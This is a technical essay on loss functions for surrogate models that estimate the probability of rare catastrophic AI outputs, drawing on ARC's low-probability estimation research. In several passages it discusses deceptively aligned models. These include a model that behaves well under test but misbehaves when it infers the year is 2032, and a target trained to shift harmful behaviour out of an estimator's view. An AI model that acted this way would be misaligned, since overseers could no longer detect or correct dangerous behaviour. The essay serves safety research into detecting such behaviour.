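# Tail-weighted training objectives for surrogate models of dangerous behaviour

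## What a surrogate model is and why average accuracy is not enough

A surrogate model stands in for another model that takes more time or computation to run. Aircraft designers, for example, fit simple formulas to slow simulations of airflow. In AI safety, the original model is itself an AI system, and the question is usually how often it does something dangerous. Researchers can run the system many times and count, which works well enough for behaviour that occurs in one run out of a hundred. For behaviour that occurs once in a million or a billion runs, counting soon requires more runs than is practical, and a surrogate that gave the same answer with less computation would be useful. But ordinary training makes a surrogate accurate on average, and events that rare have little effect on the average.

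The target model, M, is the system under study. It takes an input x and returns an output M(x). A second function, C, returns 1 if the output is dangerous and 0 if it is not. A harmful event is an output with C(M(x)) = 1. The quantity to estimate is the probability of a harmful event, P(C(M(x)) = 1), when x comes from a stated input distribution D. For the same model, this probability can be near zero on everyday requests and much higher on requests from somebody trying to break it, so it means little unless D is specified. The tail is the rare region that contains the harmful events, and the body is the common region that contains nearly everything else. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested estimators on small transformers and calls the task "low probability estimation" when the probability is too small to estimate by random sampling.

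If a behaviour has true probability p and a researcher runs the model N times, the typical relative error of the count is about √(1/(pN)). When p = 1/N, the error is 100%, the same as guessing zero without running the model. When p is below 1/N, sampling has a larger relative error than guessing zero.

Surrogates come in two kinds. A density model assigns probabilities to the target's outputs or to its activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes an input. A researcher can try to calculate the probability that C = 1 directly from this model. A distilled student is another network, usually smaller, that developers train to give the same outputs as the target. The researcher still has to run the student many times and count how often C = 1. If each run takes a hundredth of the compute, she can draw a hundred times as many samples, which lowers the 1/N floor by only a factor of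 a hundred.

Suppose a student agrees with its target on 99.99% of inputs, and the harmful event has a probability of one in a million. Disagreements are then a hundred times as common as the event, so the student could miss every harmful case, or produce about a hundred times too many, and still be 99.99% accurate.

### The engineering assistant

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, which Mark Xu wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in September 2024, argues that events nobody can find by looking are still worth worrying about. ARC is a research group that works mostly on the theory of AI alignment. Xu's example is a powerful AI engineering assistant that reads a project description x and suggests an action M(x). It must never suggest an action that leads to large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. C is a "catastrophe detector", which Xu pictures by default as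 a weaker but trusted AI system with extra time to examine the suggestion and permission to question the assistant about it. He assumes that developers have the resources to use C during training but not to check every suggestion afterwards. He also admits that ARC does not know how to build a detector as good as the argument needs.

The usual safeguard is adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that set off C and developers train M until those inputs no longer do. Even if a thorough search finds nothing, users may try inputs that the team never thought of, and some will search for failures on purpose, with more resources than the team had. The assistant might also be deceptively aligned, meaning that it is malign but behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Finally, a system spends far more time in use than in training, so a rare failure may appear only after release.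 If a catastrophe has a probability of one in a hundred million per run, a million trials have a 99% chance of showing nothing, while a billion runs in deployment would produce about ten catastrophes.

Distribution shift makes this worse. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the Center's work, Hilton (2025) says the main reason to care about probabilities below one in a billion is that they can rise a great deal when the inputs change. He describes a model that infers the year from every input and behaves perfectly unless it concludes that the year is 2032. Changing the dates on some newspaper articles may not trigger the bad behaviour, since an intelligent system would detect that other details don't fit. But a tester could randomise the details she is unsure of, such as the president's name, so that the resulting distribution includes at least one convincing imitation of an input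 from 2032. She is unlikely to draw such an input by sampling, but the probability of bad behaviour would still be above zero, and a good enough estimator would detect that.

Someone at the talk asked why the rate on one distribution should tell us about another if the fear is that the inputs will shift. Hilton replied that adversarial training has the same problem, because someone always has to come up with plausible situations. That only partly answers the question, and Xu goes further, conceding in an appendix that a deceptive system may misbehave only on one particular input that the red team cannot construct, in which case no estimate on the red team's distribution will reveal it.

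However, the estimate need not be very exact. Xu argues that catastrophic actions are too complicated for a benign system to take by chance, whereas a deceptive system will occasionally misjudge whether it is being tested and take one deliberately. The two systems' rates of catastrophic action should therefore be far apart. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten may still be good enough to distinguish them, but an estimate of zero is not.

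### Modelling the network layer by layer

Xu's proposal for getting such an estimate does not involve finding a single bad input. Treat C as a neural network too, and attach it to the end of M. The combined network takes in x and gives out 0 or 1, and it consists of layers f₀, f₁, …, fₙ₋₁, each of which turns one list of activations into the next. Random inputs produce random activations, so each layer has its own distribution, and the method approximates these distributions one after another:

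1. Start with P₀, the input distribution.
2. Push P₀ through the first layer. The exact result, f₀(P₀), is usually too complicated to write down.
3. From a family of simpler distributions, choose the member closest to f₀(P₀), and call it P₁.
4. Repeat with the next layer, and so on to the end. Pₙ is a distribution over just two values, and the probability it gives to 1 is the estimate.

The surrogate here is the chain P₁, …, Pₙ, a density model of activations. Xu defines "closest" by the standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over cases drawn from P. It is called the forward KL when P is the distribution to be imitated and Q is the surrogate.

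In the simplest version, every Pᵢ is a multivariate Gaussian. Step 3 is then easy because, by a known theorem, the Gaussian with the smallest forward KL has the same mean and covariance as f(P). A second version describes the activations as a sum of features, each a fixed direction that switches on independently of the others and with its own random strength. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, which researchers use to break activations into interpretable parts, but here the features at one layer are used to fit those at the next, through a bound on the KL that can be calculated without sampling.

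A toy case shows how this could help. Suppose C flags an action only if it is too large in 20 particular directions at once, and analysing M reveals, for each direction, a feature that is active one time in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to estimate by sampling. But this estimate depends entirely on the independence assumption, and would be far too low if the 20 features had a shared cause.

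*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) states the scheme in general form. Building such an estimator requires choosing a family of distributions, a measure of closeness (such as KL divergence), and a procedure for finding the closest member of the family.

### The "lethality" feature

Fitting a surrogate by KL divergence may be a bad option. KL is an expectation, so according to the Alignment Research Center's post, fitting by it favours features that describe typical behaviour. Xu imagines a "lethality" feature inside the network that might be very informative about whether the system is about to do something catastrophic, but almost useless for modelling what the system does on a normal day. A surrogate with room for a limited number of features would lose almost no average accuracy by leaving this one out.

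Forward KL penalises errors on rare events very little. Suppose a harmful event has a probability of one in a million under the target model, but the surrogate assigns it one in a billion, a thousandfold underestimate. If the surrogate is otherwise perfect, its forward KL is about 0.000006. A second surrogate that gets the harmful event exactly right but assigns probabilities of 51% and 49% to a common fifty-fifty choice has a forward KL of about 0.0002, more than thirty times as large. Fitting by KL would therefore prioritise correcting the small error on the common choice over the thousandfold error on the harmful event.

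There are two separate problems here. The first is a shortage of data: an ordinary sparse autoencoder learns from samples, and if catastrophic inputs are rare the samples probably contain none. Calculating the loss analytically gets round that, since the calculation takes in every region of the distribution, sampled or not. The second problem remains even then, because the calculation still weights each region by its probability. Xu therefore wants a loss "more sensitive to distributional differences that affect catastrophe probability", and he calls its precise definition one of the major open questions for the approach. (He also thinks layer-by-layer modelling is flawed in its structure, partly because it forgets how earlier layers computed their values, and a better loss would not repair that.)

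### What the Center has done since

The Alignment Research Center does not appear to have published such a loss. *Competing with sampling*, which it published in November 2025, instead sets a new goal of finding estimators that work from a network's structure and do at least as well as random sampling for the same computing time, as measured by squared error.

Squared error also barely penalizes estimators that miss rare events. Estimating the probability p of a yes-or-no event from N samples gives an expected squared error of about p/N, while always answering zero gives p². Always answering zero therefore does at least as well as sampling when p is below roughly 1/N. The Center wants its estimators to match sampling at every budget N, and always answering zero fails this test once N exceeds 1/p. At practical budgets, though, the test alone does not distinguish a good estimator of a very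 rare event from a useless one.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) comes closest to an answer. It studies multilayer perceptrons, which are plain feedforward networks, with random weights. Its method carries cumulants from layer to layer. Cumulants are summary statistics of a distribution. The first two are the mean and the covariance, and the higher ones describe departures from the Gaussian shape. As Wu had pointed out, using cumulants beyond the second order no longer amounts to picking the nearest member of a family of distributions, so the question of which divergence to minimise does not arise in the same form.

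They also tested the method on rare events. They replaced the last activation function with a threshold, so that the method estimated the probability of exceeding 3, and compared the results with sampling at similar computing cost, about N = 5,700 samples. The method's relative error stayed under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, or around two in a million. It beat every baseline until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N. An estimate of zero would have a relative error of 100%, so the result is evidence about tails, though only in random networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that specific higher-order departures can become much more important in a trained network, and that the algorithm would need some kind of advice about which ones to track. Nobody has yet shown how to supply that advice.

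Later publications do not take this further. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, the Center's new executive director mentions using explanations of a network to "define a better loss function", but he means a loss for training the AI system itself. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026), which still measures performance by squared error, reports a counterexample to a stronger conjecture that structural estimators can always beat sampling by a certain margin.

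### Four objectives and three uses

Other fields have had to model rare events accurately for longer, and they offer four families of training objectives that could replace plain forward KL.

- Risk-sensitive divergences replace KL with a measure on which large errors in relative probability cost much more. The chi-square divergence and the higher-order Rényi divergences are the main examples.
- Weighted likelihoods keep the usual training loss but multiply each example's share of it by a weight, so that dangerous or extreme cases count for more than their frequency.
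- Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. Minimising it takes the remaining cases out of the objective altogether.
- Extreme-value fitting leaves the body alone. It takes the highest observed values of some danger score, fits a curve whose form comes from probability theory, and extrapolates to values that nobody has observed.

Which of them to use depends on what the surrogate is for, because an error that makes it useless for one purpose may be harmless for another.

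Estimating a probability requires the most complete surrogate. If there are ten equally likely routes to the harmful event and the surrogate contains only one, the estimate comes out ten times too low, and the error can't be detected from the surrogate's own samples. Hilton makes this point about importance sampling, in which researchers draw from a substitute distribution that produces the event more often and then correct for the substitution. Ideally, the substitute raises the probability of all the harmful cases evenly rather than concentrating on a tiny subset of them.

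A surrogate can be much less accurate when it is used to find examples of a dangerous behaviour than when it is used to estimate the behaviour's probability. A red team needs only one route to the behaviour, and it can check each candidate by running the target model, so a false alarm wastes a single run. The surrogate's probabilities can be wrong by a factor of a million as long as it leads the team to a harmful behaviour. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, a 2026 post, makes this distinction between two closely related techniques, one that amplifies rare behaviours so that they can be found and one that estimates how probable they are.

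The third use is as a training signal. Developers estimate the probability of catastrophe and then adjust the target model to lower the estimate. The potential gain is large because ordinary training may never sample the rare event, though the Alignment Research Center (ARC) notes that the resulting model might avoid the event at the expense of other aspects of its performance. A constant error does little damage, because even if the estimate is always ten times too high, lowering it still lowers the true probability. An error that varies with the target's weights can do more damage, because training lowers the estimate by whatever change is easiest, and that change may move the harmful behaviour to where the surrogate does not detect it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer's account of ARC's plan, therefore calls for an "adversarially robust estimator", one that stays accurate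 while the target is trained to lower its estimate.

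## Mathematical results on divergences and rare events

A divergence, such as forward KL, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. If a surrogate gives a harmful event probability q when the true probability is p, this error alone sets a minimum value for each divergence. The larger the minimum, the more training penalises the error. The minimum is tiny for forward KL and much larger for some other divergences. Only one of those others keeps q from falling more than a fixed factor below p, and sampling can never confirm that its value is low.

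P is the target's distribution and Q is the surrogate's. The standard properties of the divergences below come from the reference article *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012).

- Forward KL, or KL(P‖Q), is the average of ln(P/Q) over cases from P.
- Reverse KL, or KL(Q‖P), is the average of ln(Q/P) over cases from Q.
- The chi-square divergence is χ² = Σ(P − Q)²/Q. This is the average of the squared relative error, (P/Q − 1)², over cases from Q.
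- The Rényi divergence of order α is D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln Σ P^α Q^(1−α).

The order α of the Rényi divergence sets how heavily large ratios of P to Q count. At order 1 the divergence is forward KL, at order 2 it is ln(1 + χ²), and at infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest ratio of P to Q. The divergence never decreases as α increases, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

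### The price of one error

All these divergences obey the data-processing inequality, so applying the same function to both distributions cannot increase the divergence between them. If the function is C, which maps each output to 1 (harmful) or 0 (harmless), P becomes the pair (p, 1 − p) and Q becomes (q, 1 − q). The divergence between these pairs is therefore a lower bound on the divergence between the full distributions. A surrogate reaches this bound exactly when its only error is in the event's total probability.

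Suppose p is 10⁻⁶ and the surrogate's estimate q is 10⁻¹², a millionfold underestimate. The forward KL between (p, 1 − p) and (q, 1 − q) is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The first term is 13.8 × 10⁻⁶ and the second is about −10⁻⁶, so the total is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ nats. The table gives the same calculation for the other divergences, and for a milder error in which q is half of p.

| Divergence | Minimum when q = 10⁻¹² | Minimum when q = p/2 |
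|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Reverse KL | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Chi-square | 1.0 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.69 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Maximum log ratio (infinite order) | 13.8 | 0.69 |

Of these divergences, reverse KL penalises missing the event the least. Even if a surrogate gives the event no probability, its reverse KL is only −ln(1 − p), or about one in a million, so the penalty for omitting an event roughly equals its probability. Forward KL becomes infinite when q reaches zero, but it rises so slowly as q falls that a millionfold underestimate barely increases it.

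Chi-square is much better at prioritising errors on rare events. The earlier surrogate that gave 51% and 49% to a fifty-fifty choice has a chi-square of 0.0004, so training on chi-square would correct the millionfold error long before the error on the common choice. The thousandfold underestimate from the same comparison has a chi-square of about 0.001, so it also ranks above the error on the common choice, whereas under forward KL it ranked below.

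The right-hand column is less encouraging. A researcher usually knows only the total divergence, not where the errors are. To be sure that q is at least half of p, she would need a total chi-square below 5 × 10⁻⁷, which a surrogate of a language model is unlikely to approach. If training stops at a chi-square of 0.0004, all of it may come from a harmless fifty-fifty choice or from the harmful event. In the second case, q could be 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, four hundred times too low. If training on forward KL stops at 0.0002, q could be about 10⁻⁹³ by the same calculation. The maximum log ratio is the only measure whose requirement does not depend on p. A value below 0.69 (ln 2) rules out underestimating any event, however rare, by more than a factor of two.

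These divergences can stay small even when the surrogate greatly overestimates a rare event's probability. If the event has probability 10⁻¹² and the surrogate assigns it 10⁻⁶, forward KL, chi-square and the Rényi divergences of every order, including infinity, are only about 10⁻⁶. To limit errors in both directions, a researcher has to control both the divergence of P from Q and that of Q from P. A red team can tolerate false alarms from a surrogate, but someone who uses estimated catastrophe rates to distinguish benign systems from deceptive ones cannot.

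### The general bound

The inequality behind these numbers takes two lines to derive. After the data-processing step, the sum inside the Rényi divergence has two terms, one for the harmful event and one for everything else. Neither is negative, so dropping the second gives

exp((α − 1) · D_α(P‖Q)) ≥ p^α q^(1−α),

and solving for q gives, for any event A and any order α above 1,

Q(A) ≥ P(A)^(α/(α−1)) · exp(−D_α(P‖Q)).

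Cryptographers call this bound "probability preservation". In *Improved Security Proofs in Lattice-Based Cryptography* (Bai, Lepoint and colleagues, 2017), A is the event that an attacker breaks a scheme. If the attack succeeds with good probability under the real distribution, the bound guarantees that it also succeeds reasonably often under the slightly different distribution that the security proof uses. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) gives a second proof of the bound, using Hölder's inequality.

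At order 2 the exponent is 2, and the bound becomes q ≥ p²/(1 + χ²). A surrogate with a chi-square of 1 may assign an event roughly the square of its true probability. For a one-in-a-million event, the bound allows q to be as low as 5 × 10⁻¹³, and the example in the table, at 10⁻¹², is within a factor of two of that. The bound is too pessimistic when the two distributions are nearly identical. At zero divergence q must equal p, but the formula still guarantees only q ≥ p². *Renyi Differential Privacy* lists this gap as an open problem. For a single event, the two-outcome calculation gives a tighter bound.

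Higher orders bring the exponent closer to 1. At order 10 it is 10/9, which turns one in a million into about 0.2 in a million. The loss from the exponent falls to a factor of e, about 2.7, when α − 1 equals ln(1/p). This requires an order of about 15 for a one-in-a-million event and about 22 for a one-in-a-billion event. The exponent is exactly 1 only at infinite order, where the bound becomes q ≥ p · exp(−D_∞). But the divergence also grows with the order, so an intermediate order often gives the best guarantee for a given pair of distributions.

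*Renyi Differential Privacy* gives figures that show how the guarantee weakens as events get rarer. If two distributions have a Rényi divergence of order 10 of at most 0.1 in both directions, an event with probability 0.5 under one must have a probability between 0.419 and 0.586 under the other. For an event with probability 0.001, the range is 0.00042 to 0.00218, and for one in a million it is 0.195 to 4.36 in a million. The paper treats this as a drawback, because a person has to estimate the baseline risk before deciding whether the possible increase is tolerable. Users of surrogates have the same problem, since they need a rough idea of p to know how far q might be from it.

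For order 1, the KL divergence, the corresponding bound is Pinsker's inequality, Q(A) ≥ P(A) − √(KL/2). As Bai and colleagues point out, it is useful for unlikely events only if the KL divergence is very small. If P(A) is one in a million, the lower bound on Q(A) is above zero only when KL is below 2 × 10⁻¹².

In this literature, the work that comes closest to a theory of surrogates is *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence* (Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis, 2013). When a model's rare-event probabilities are too hard to calculate, they suggest replacing it with the closest model in Rényi divergence for which the calculation is possible. They then use the divergence in both directions to bound the true probability from above and below. A well-known identity for KL already gives tight bounds on ordinary probabilities, but they argue that it is no use for rare events, where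 relative errors usually matter more than absolute ones. Their examples include Gaussian variables and a simple queue, for which the divergence has an exact formula, but nobody has such a formula for a language model and its surrogate.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) also gives a version for small changes in a model's parameters, which bounds how fast ln P(A) changes as a parameter moves. The usual Cramér–Rao type of bound is the standard deviation of the score divided by √P(A), where the score is the rate at which a sample's log probability changes with the parameter. For a one-in-a-million event, this bound is a thousand standard deviations, which is useless because the true value is usually moderate. The paper replaces it with the smallest value of (H(a) + M)/a over positive a, where H(a) is the logarithm of the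 average of exp(a × score) and M = −ln P(A). If the score is Gaussian, the new bound is √(2M) standard deviations, or 5.3 for a one-in-a-million event.

One calculation of this kind covers every event with probability at least e^(−M), so nobody has to define the harmful event in advance. However, it deals only with small parameter changes within one family of models, so it could apply to a slightly altered copy of the target but not to a student with a different architecture.

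### Why the stronger divergences are hard to estimate

These bounds favour training on chi-square or a stronger divergence, but such divergences are hard to measure. In the worked example, the whole chi-square value of 1 comes from a single event, which the surrogate produces once in a trillion draws. A researcher who draws a billion outputs from the surrogate will almost certainly see no harmful ones and will measure a chi-square of about zero.

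Sampling from the target works better, because chi-square also equals the average of P/Q over the target's outputs, minus 1. The harmful event then appears on average once in a million draws, with a ratio of a million. But a million draws have a 37% chance of missing it, and if it appears twice, the estimate doubles. Chi-square therefore gives the event the right weight only when the data contain it, and the shortage of data is as bad as before. For the maximum log ratio, samples can give only a lower bound, because an output that hasn't been drawn may have a higher ratio.

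The estimate can also fail in a way that more samples won't fix. When Q is narrower than P, the ratio w = P/Q tends to have a fat tail, as Wang, Liu and Liu (2018) explain in *Variational Inference with Tail-adaptive f-Divergence*. The chance that w exceeds a large number t falls only as t^(−α*), where α* is the tail index, and the average of w^α is finite only if α is below α*. For two Gaussians with the same mean, the index is σ_P²/(σ_P² − σ_Q²). A surrogate with half the target's variance has an index of 2, so its chi-square is infinite. At three-quarters of the variance, the index is 4 and chi-square is finite, but the usual estimate of it from the surrogate's samples still has infinite variance.

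In practice nobody knows the tail index, and it changes as training changes Q. Wang and colleagues considered estimating it at every step but decided against it because the estimate needs many samples and may make training unstable if it is too high.

Calculating the loss analytically, as the Alignment Research Center hopes to do for activations, would remove the sampling error, but an infinite divergence would still be infinite.

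### Ranks in place of ratios

Wang and colleagues solve this by using only the order of the ratios, not their size. Their method fits Q in small steps. Each step draws a batch of n samples from Q, computes w for each, and moves Q's parameters by a weighted average of the updates computed from each sample. With an ordinary divergence of order α, the weight is w^α, so one sample with an enormous ratio can determine the whole step. They instead weight each sample by F(w)^β, where F(w) is the fraction of the batch with a ratio of at least w, and β is negative.

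With β = −1, the sample with the largest ratio gets weight n, the next gets n/2, the one after that n/3, and so on. In a batch of 100, the top sample has about 19% of the total weight, whether its ratio is ten or ten million. These weights correspond to minimising an f-divergence, a class that includes KL and chi-square and is defined by averaging a convex function of P/Q. In this case the function changes as Q changes. The theory requires β to be above −1, but β = −1 nearly always gave the best results.

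The experiments tested how well the methods cover several regions, but did not test rare events. In one, the target was a mixture of ten equal Gaussian bumps. All the methods performed about equally well in two dimensions, but in ten dimensions the rank-based method came closest to finding every bump. It also had the best test scores on most of ten regression datasets, usually by a small margin. On the Boston data, for instance, its average error was 2.83, against 2.96 for reverse KL. A fixed order of 0.5 did better on a few datasets.

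But each of those ten bumps holds a tenth of the probability, a hundred thousand times more than a one-in-a-million event. If a batch contains no harmful output, ranking the batch cannot add one. If it does contain one, a tenfold underestimate gets the same weight as a millionfold one, as long as each ranks first in its batch. Because the function changes during training, there is also no fixed divergence to put into the event bound at the end. The method makes the training steps stable but gives no guarantee about q.

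### Matching the order to the tail

In a later paper, *Adaptive importance sampling for heavy-tailed distributions via α-divergence minimization* (2023), Guilmeau, Branchini and colleagues keep the powers of P/Q but choose the order to suit the tail. The α-divergence uses the same sum as the Rényi divergence, without the logarithm. Their method is for importance sampling, where the substitute distribution Q is called the proposal and P/Q is a sample's importance weight.

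The proposals are Student-t distributions, which look like Gaussians with heavier tails. A parameter ν sets how heavy: at ν = 1 the distribution has no mean or variance, and as ν grows it approaches a Gaussian. Earlier methods gave the proposal the same mean and covariance as the target, which is impossible if the target has none. Guilmeau and colleagues first raise the target's density to the power α and rescale it. The result has lighter tails, so its mean and covariance can exist when the target's do not. Using those as the location and scale of the Student-t gives the smallest α-divergence of order

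α = 1 + 2/(ν + d),

where d is the number of dimensions. A search procedure then adjusts ν, using a generalised effective sample size as its estimate of the divergence. (The ordinary effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted ones. For N draws it tends to N/(1 + χ²), so it has the weakness already described: if the draws miss the harmful event, it looks excellent.)

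On artificial targets with up to 32 dimensions, the method beat an established alternative at every ν where both could run, sometimes with ten times the effective sample size. The version that adjusts ν found the target's true ν of 2. On data from a clinical trial with 34 patients, it again had the best average, though its results varied more between runs.

The formula for α gives an order close to 1 in high dimensions, which makes the bound very weak for rare events. With one dimension and ν = 1, the order is 2, which is chi-square. With 32 dimensions and ν = 2, it is only 1.06, and the exponent in the event bound is 18. The guaranteed probability of a one-in-a-million event would then be about 10⁻¹⁰⁸ at best. A layer of a neural network may have thousands of dimensions, and the order would then be almost the same as that of plain KL.

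Any protection the method offers therefore comes from the shape of the Student-t distribution, not from the divergence. If the target is a Student-t, the best fit is the target itself. But a single Student-t cannot represent harmful outputs that form a small, separate cluster far from everything else. Guilmeau and colleagues suggest mixtures for targets with several clusters, but leave that to future work.

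### Treating the harmful region separately

Both methods try to find one divergence for the whole distribution. It is also possible to divide the problem. Let P_A be the target's distribution given that the event happens, let P_B be its distribution given that it doesn't, and define Q_A and Q_B the same way for the surrogate. Forward KL then splits exactly:

KL(P‖Q) = kl(p, q) + p · KL(P_A‖Q_A) + (1 − p) · KL(P_B‖Q_B).

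The term kl(p, q) is the two-outcome divergence from the table. The middle term measures how well the surrogate describes the different kinds of harmful output, and its multiplier is p. For a one-in-a-million event, then, a surrogate that gets these outputs completely wrong loses almost nothing. A designer can remove the multiplier and penalise errors in q on a logarithmic scale:

L = a · (ln q − ln p)² + b · D_α(P_A‖Q_A) + c · KL(P_B‖Q_B),

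with a, b and c chosen to suit the purpose.

The objective needs the first term because D_α(P_A‖Q_A) does not depend on q, the total probability the surrogate assigns to harmful outputs. This divergence is zero if the surrogate gets the relative probabilities of harmful outputs exactly right, even if q is 10⁻¹². Training the whole surrogate on harmful examples without the first term would also be a mistake, because D_α(P_A‖Q) equals D_α(P_A‖Q_A) − ln q. Training would lower −ln q by pushing q towards 1, and the surrogate would greatly overestimate how often harmful outputs occur.

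Dividing the problem helps because the routes to the event are not rare within the harmful region. Suppose one route accounts for a tenth of the harmful cases, and the chi-square divergence between P_A and Q_A is 1. The surrogate could then give that route as little as 0.85% of the harmful cases, about a twelfth of its true share. For the whole distribution, the same chi-square allowed an error of a factor of a million. If training reduces the chi-square to 0.1, the route's share can be at most 2.6 times too low.

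However, the loss contains p, and anyone who already knows p doesn't need a surrogate to estimate it. The design makes sense only if a researcher first obtains one good estimate of p and a collection of harmful examples, then uses the surrogate for something else, such as finding more examples or measuring how often each route occurs.

Splitting a small probability into a product of larger ones is one way to obtain both an estimate of a rare event's probability and examples of the event. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They score each response for severity, keep the fraction of prompts with the most severe responses, generate variations on those prompts that are at least as severe, and repeat until they reach the severity threshold. The event's probability is the product of the fractions kept, so six stages that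 each keep one in ten reach one in a million. They tested ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of severe behaviour. The last stage also leaves a sample of prompts that cause the behaviour.

The behaviours were excessively long answers and, on the open-weight models, endless repetition, both of which come in degrees. A harmful event that is either present or absent has no intermediate degrees for the procedure to work through. Each stage also starts from the survivors of the one before, so the procedure may never find a path to harm that begins with an innocuous-looking response. In that case it underestimates p, and the loss above would train the surrogate to reproduce the error. The probabilities also refer to an artificial distribution of prompts, built from another language model's word representations,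 and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

### Faults that no loss can repair

Whatever the loss, training can only find a surrogate within the chosen model class. The Alignment Research Center gives two reasons to think that the class of surrogates that model a network's activations layer by layer does not contain the right one.

One limitation is that layer-by-layer modelling does not keep track of how the network computed each value. Let h be a complicated function that gives 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, in a pattern that looks random. The first layer takes an input x and passes on the pair (x, h(x)). The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two values agree. They always agree, so the true probability of a 1 is 100%. But if h is too complicated for the surrogate to represent, the surrogate has to treat the stored value as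 a coin flip unrelated to x. It then treats the second layer as comparing two independent coin flips, so it estimates the probability of a 1 as 50%.

Changing the divergence makes no difference here. The true distribution of the pair is the surrogate's distribution restricted to the half of cases in which the values match, and van Erven and Harremoës show that the Rényi divergence for such a restriction is the same at every order, in this case ln 2. The divergence reflects the error at every order, but minimizing it can't produce a better surrogate because the family doesn't contain one. The error also grows with the number of values. If a network checked 20 such values and the surrogate treated them all as independent, it would assign a probability of about one in a million to something that happens every time.

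In the Center's post, Xu suggests noticing that the two layers perform the same calculation and modelling h(x) as a single coin flip that both use. This makes the estimate correct, but it requires modelling all the activations at once instead of one layer at a time, which leads to the second fault.

A surrogate that models all of a network's activations may give positive probability to inconsistent combinations, meaning sets of values that no input could produce. The network may contain checks on its own consistency that always pass in reality, but such a surrogate would predict that they sometimes fail. If a catastrophe depended on a failed check, the surrogate's estimate of its probability could be unrelated to the network's real behaviour.

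Suppose instead that the model allows only consistent combinations. Its distribution over activations then corresponds to some distribution over real inputs, so it can give a catastrophe positive probability only if some real input causes one. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a random function that is equally likely to be 0 on all N inputs or 1 on exactly one of them, with no practical way to tell which. The reasonable estimate of the probability of a 1 is 1/(2N). A consistent model can produce this estimate only if it has information that the special input exists. That information is generally unavailable, so the model must produce an estimate of zero, which an estimator of rare catastrophes must avoid.

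The choice of divergence only determines which of these problems the surrogate has. Reverse KL is infinite if Q gives any probability to something impossible under P, so minimising it forces the surrogate to be consistent. Forward KL and the higher Rényi orders penalise inconsistency only slightly. If a surrogate puts a fraction ε of its probability on impossible combinations and is otherwise right, its divergence is −ln(1 − ε) at every order, or about ε for small ε.

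Xu proposes dropping the requirement for a probability distribution. The estimate might instead come directly from summary statistics such as moments, even if no distribution could have those moments, as long as no one knows of a specific contradiction among them. The Center's later work with cumulants, which avoids having to choose a divergence, is a step in this direction.

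## Mathematical results on weighted likelihoods

Researchers use "weighted likelihood" for two different ways of weighting the training loss. Some draw training examples from a proposal distribution that produces harmful outputs more often than the target does, then use weights to correct for this oversampling. Others draw examples from the target and give the harmful ones extra weight because they matter more. Only the second method changes the best-fitting surrogate, and it can make the surrogate overestimate the probability of a rare harm ninetyfold.

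### Weights that cancel a change in sampling

Let P be the target's distribution and R the proposal, and weight each example by its importance weight, P(y)/R(y). For any function h, the average of (P/R)·h over draws from R equals the average of h over draws from P, because R cancels. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) starts from this identity. If h is the ordinary training loss, −ln Q, then the weighted loss has the same expected value as the ordinary loss on the target's own outputs. The best surrogate is therefore the same, and the weighted loss penalizes errors on rare events as weakly as plain forward KL does. Weighting changes only the variance, which is the random error from a limited sample.

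Suppose the harmful event has a probability of one in a million, and the proposal produces it half the time without changing the relative probabilities of the harmful outputs. A million draws from the target contain about one harmful output, while a million from the proposal contain about 500,000, each with a weight of 0.000002. These weights add up to about one, so the harmful outputs have the same total weight as in the target sample, but the surrogate is trained on many different ones. An estimate of the event's probability from the million proposal draws has a relative error of about 0.1%. Sampling from the target would take a trillion draws to reach the same accuracy.

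The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is the equivalent number of equally weighted samples. In this example it is about 500,000, which suggests that the proposal wastes half the draws, even though it is far better than the target for the harmful event. This is because the effective sample size mostly reflects the body of the distribution, where nearly all the weight is. Calculating it from the harmful examples alone is more informative, and gives 500,000 for the proposal and about 1 for the target.

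Neither version detects poor coverage, because both figures would stay at about 500,000 even if the proposal missed most of the routes to the event. Proposals trained for the purpose can fail in the same way.

### Weights that express harm

Suppose the examples come from the target, and each has a weight w(y) that reflects how harmful it is. If g is the true density of the outcomes and f is the surrogate's density, the expected loss is −Σ w(y)g(y) ln f(y). Dividing by the constant W = Σ w(y)g(y) gives the ordinary expected log loss for data with density w(y)g(y)/W. The best fit is therefore f(y) = w(y)g(y)/W. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) credit the general result, which also holds for other losses, to Gneiting and Ranjan's *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* (2011).

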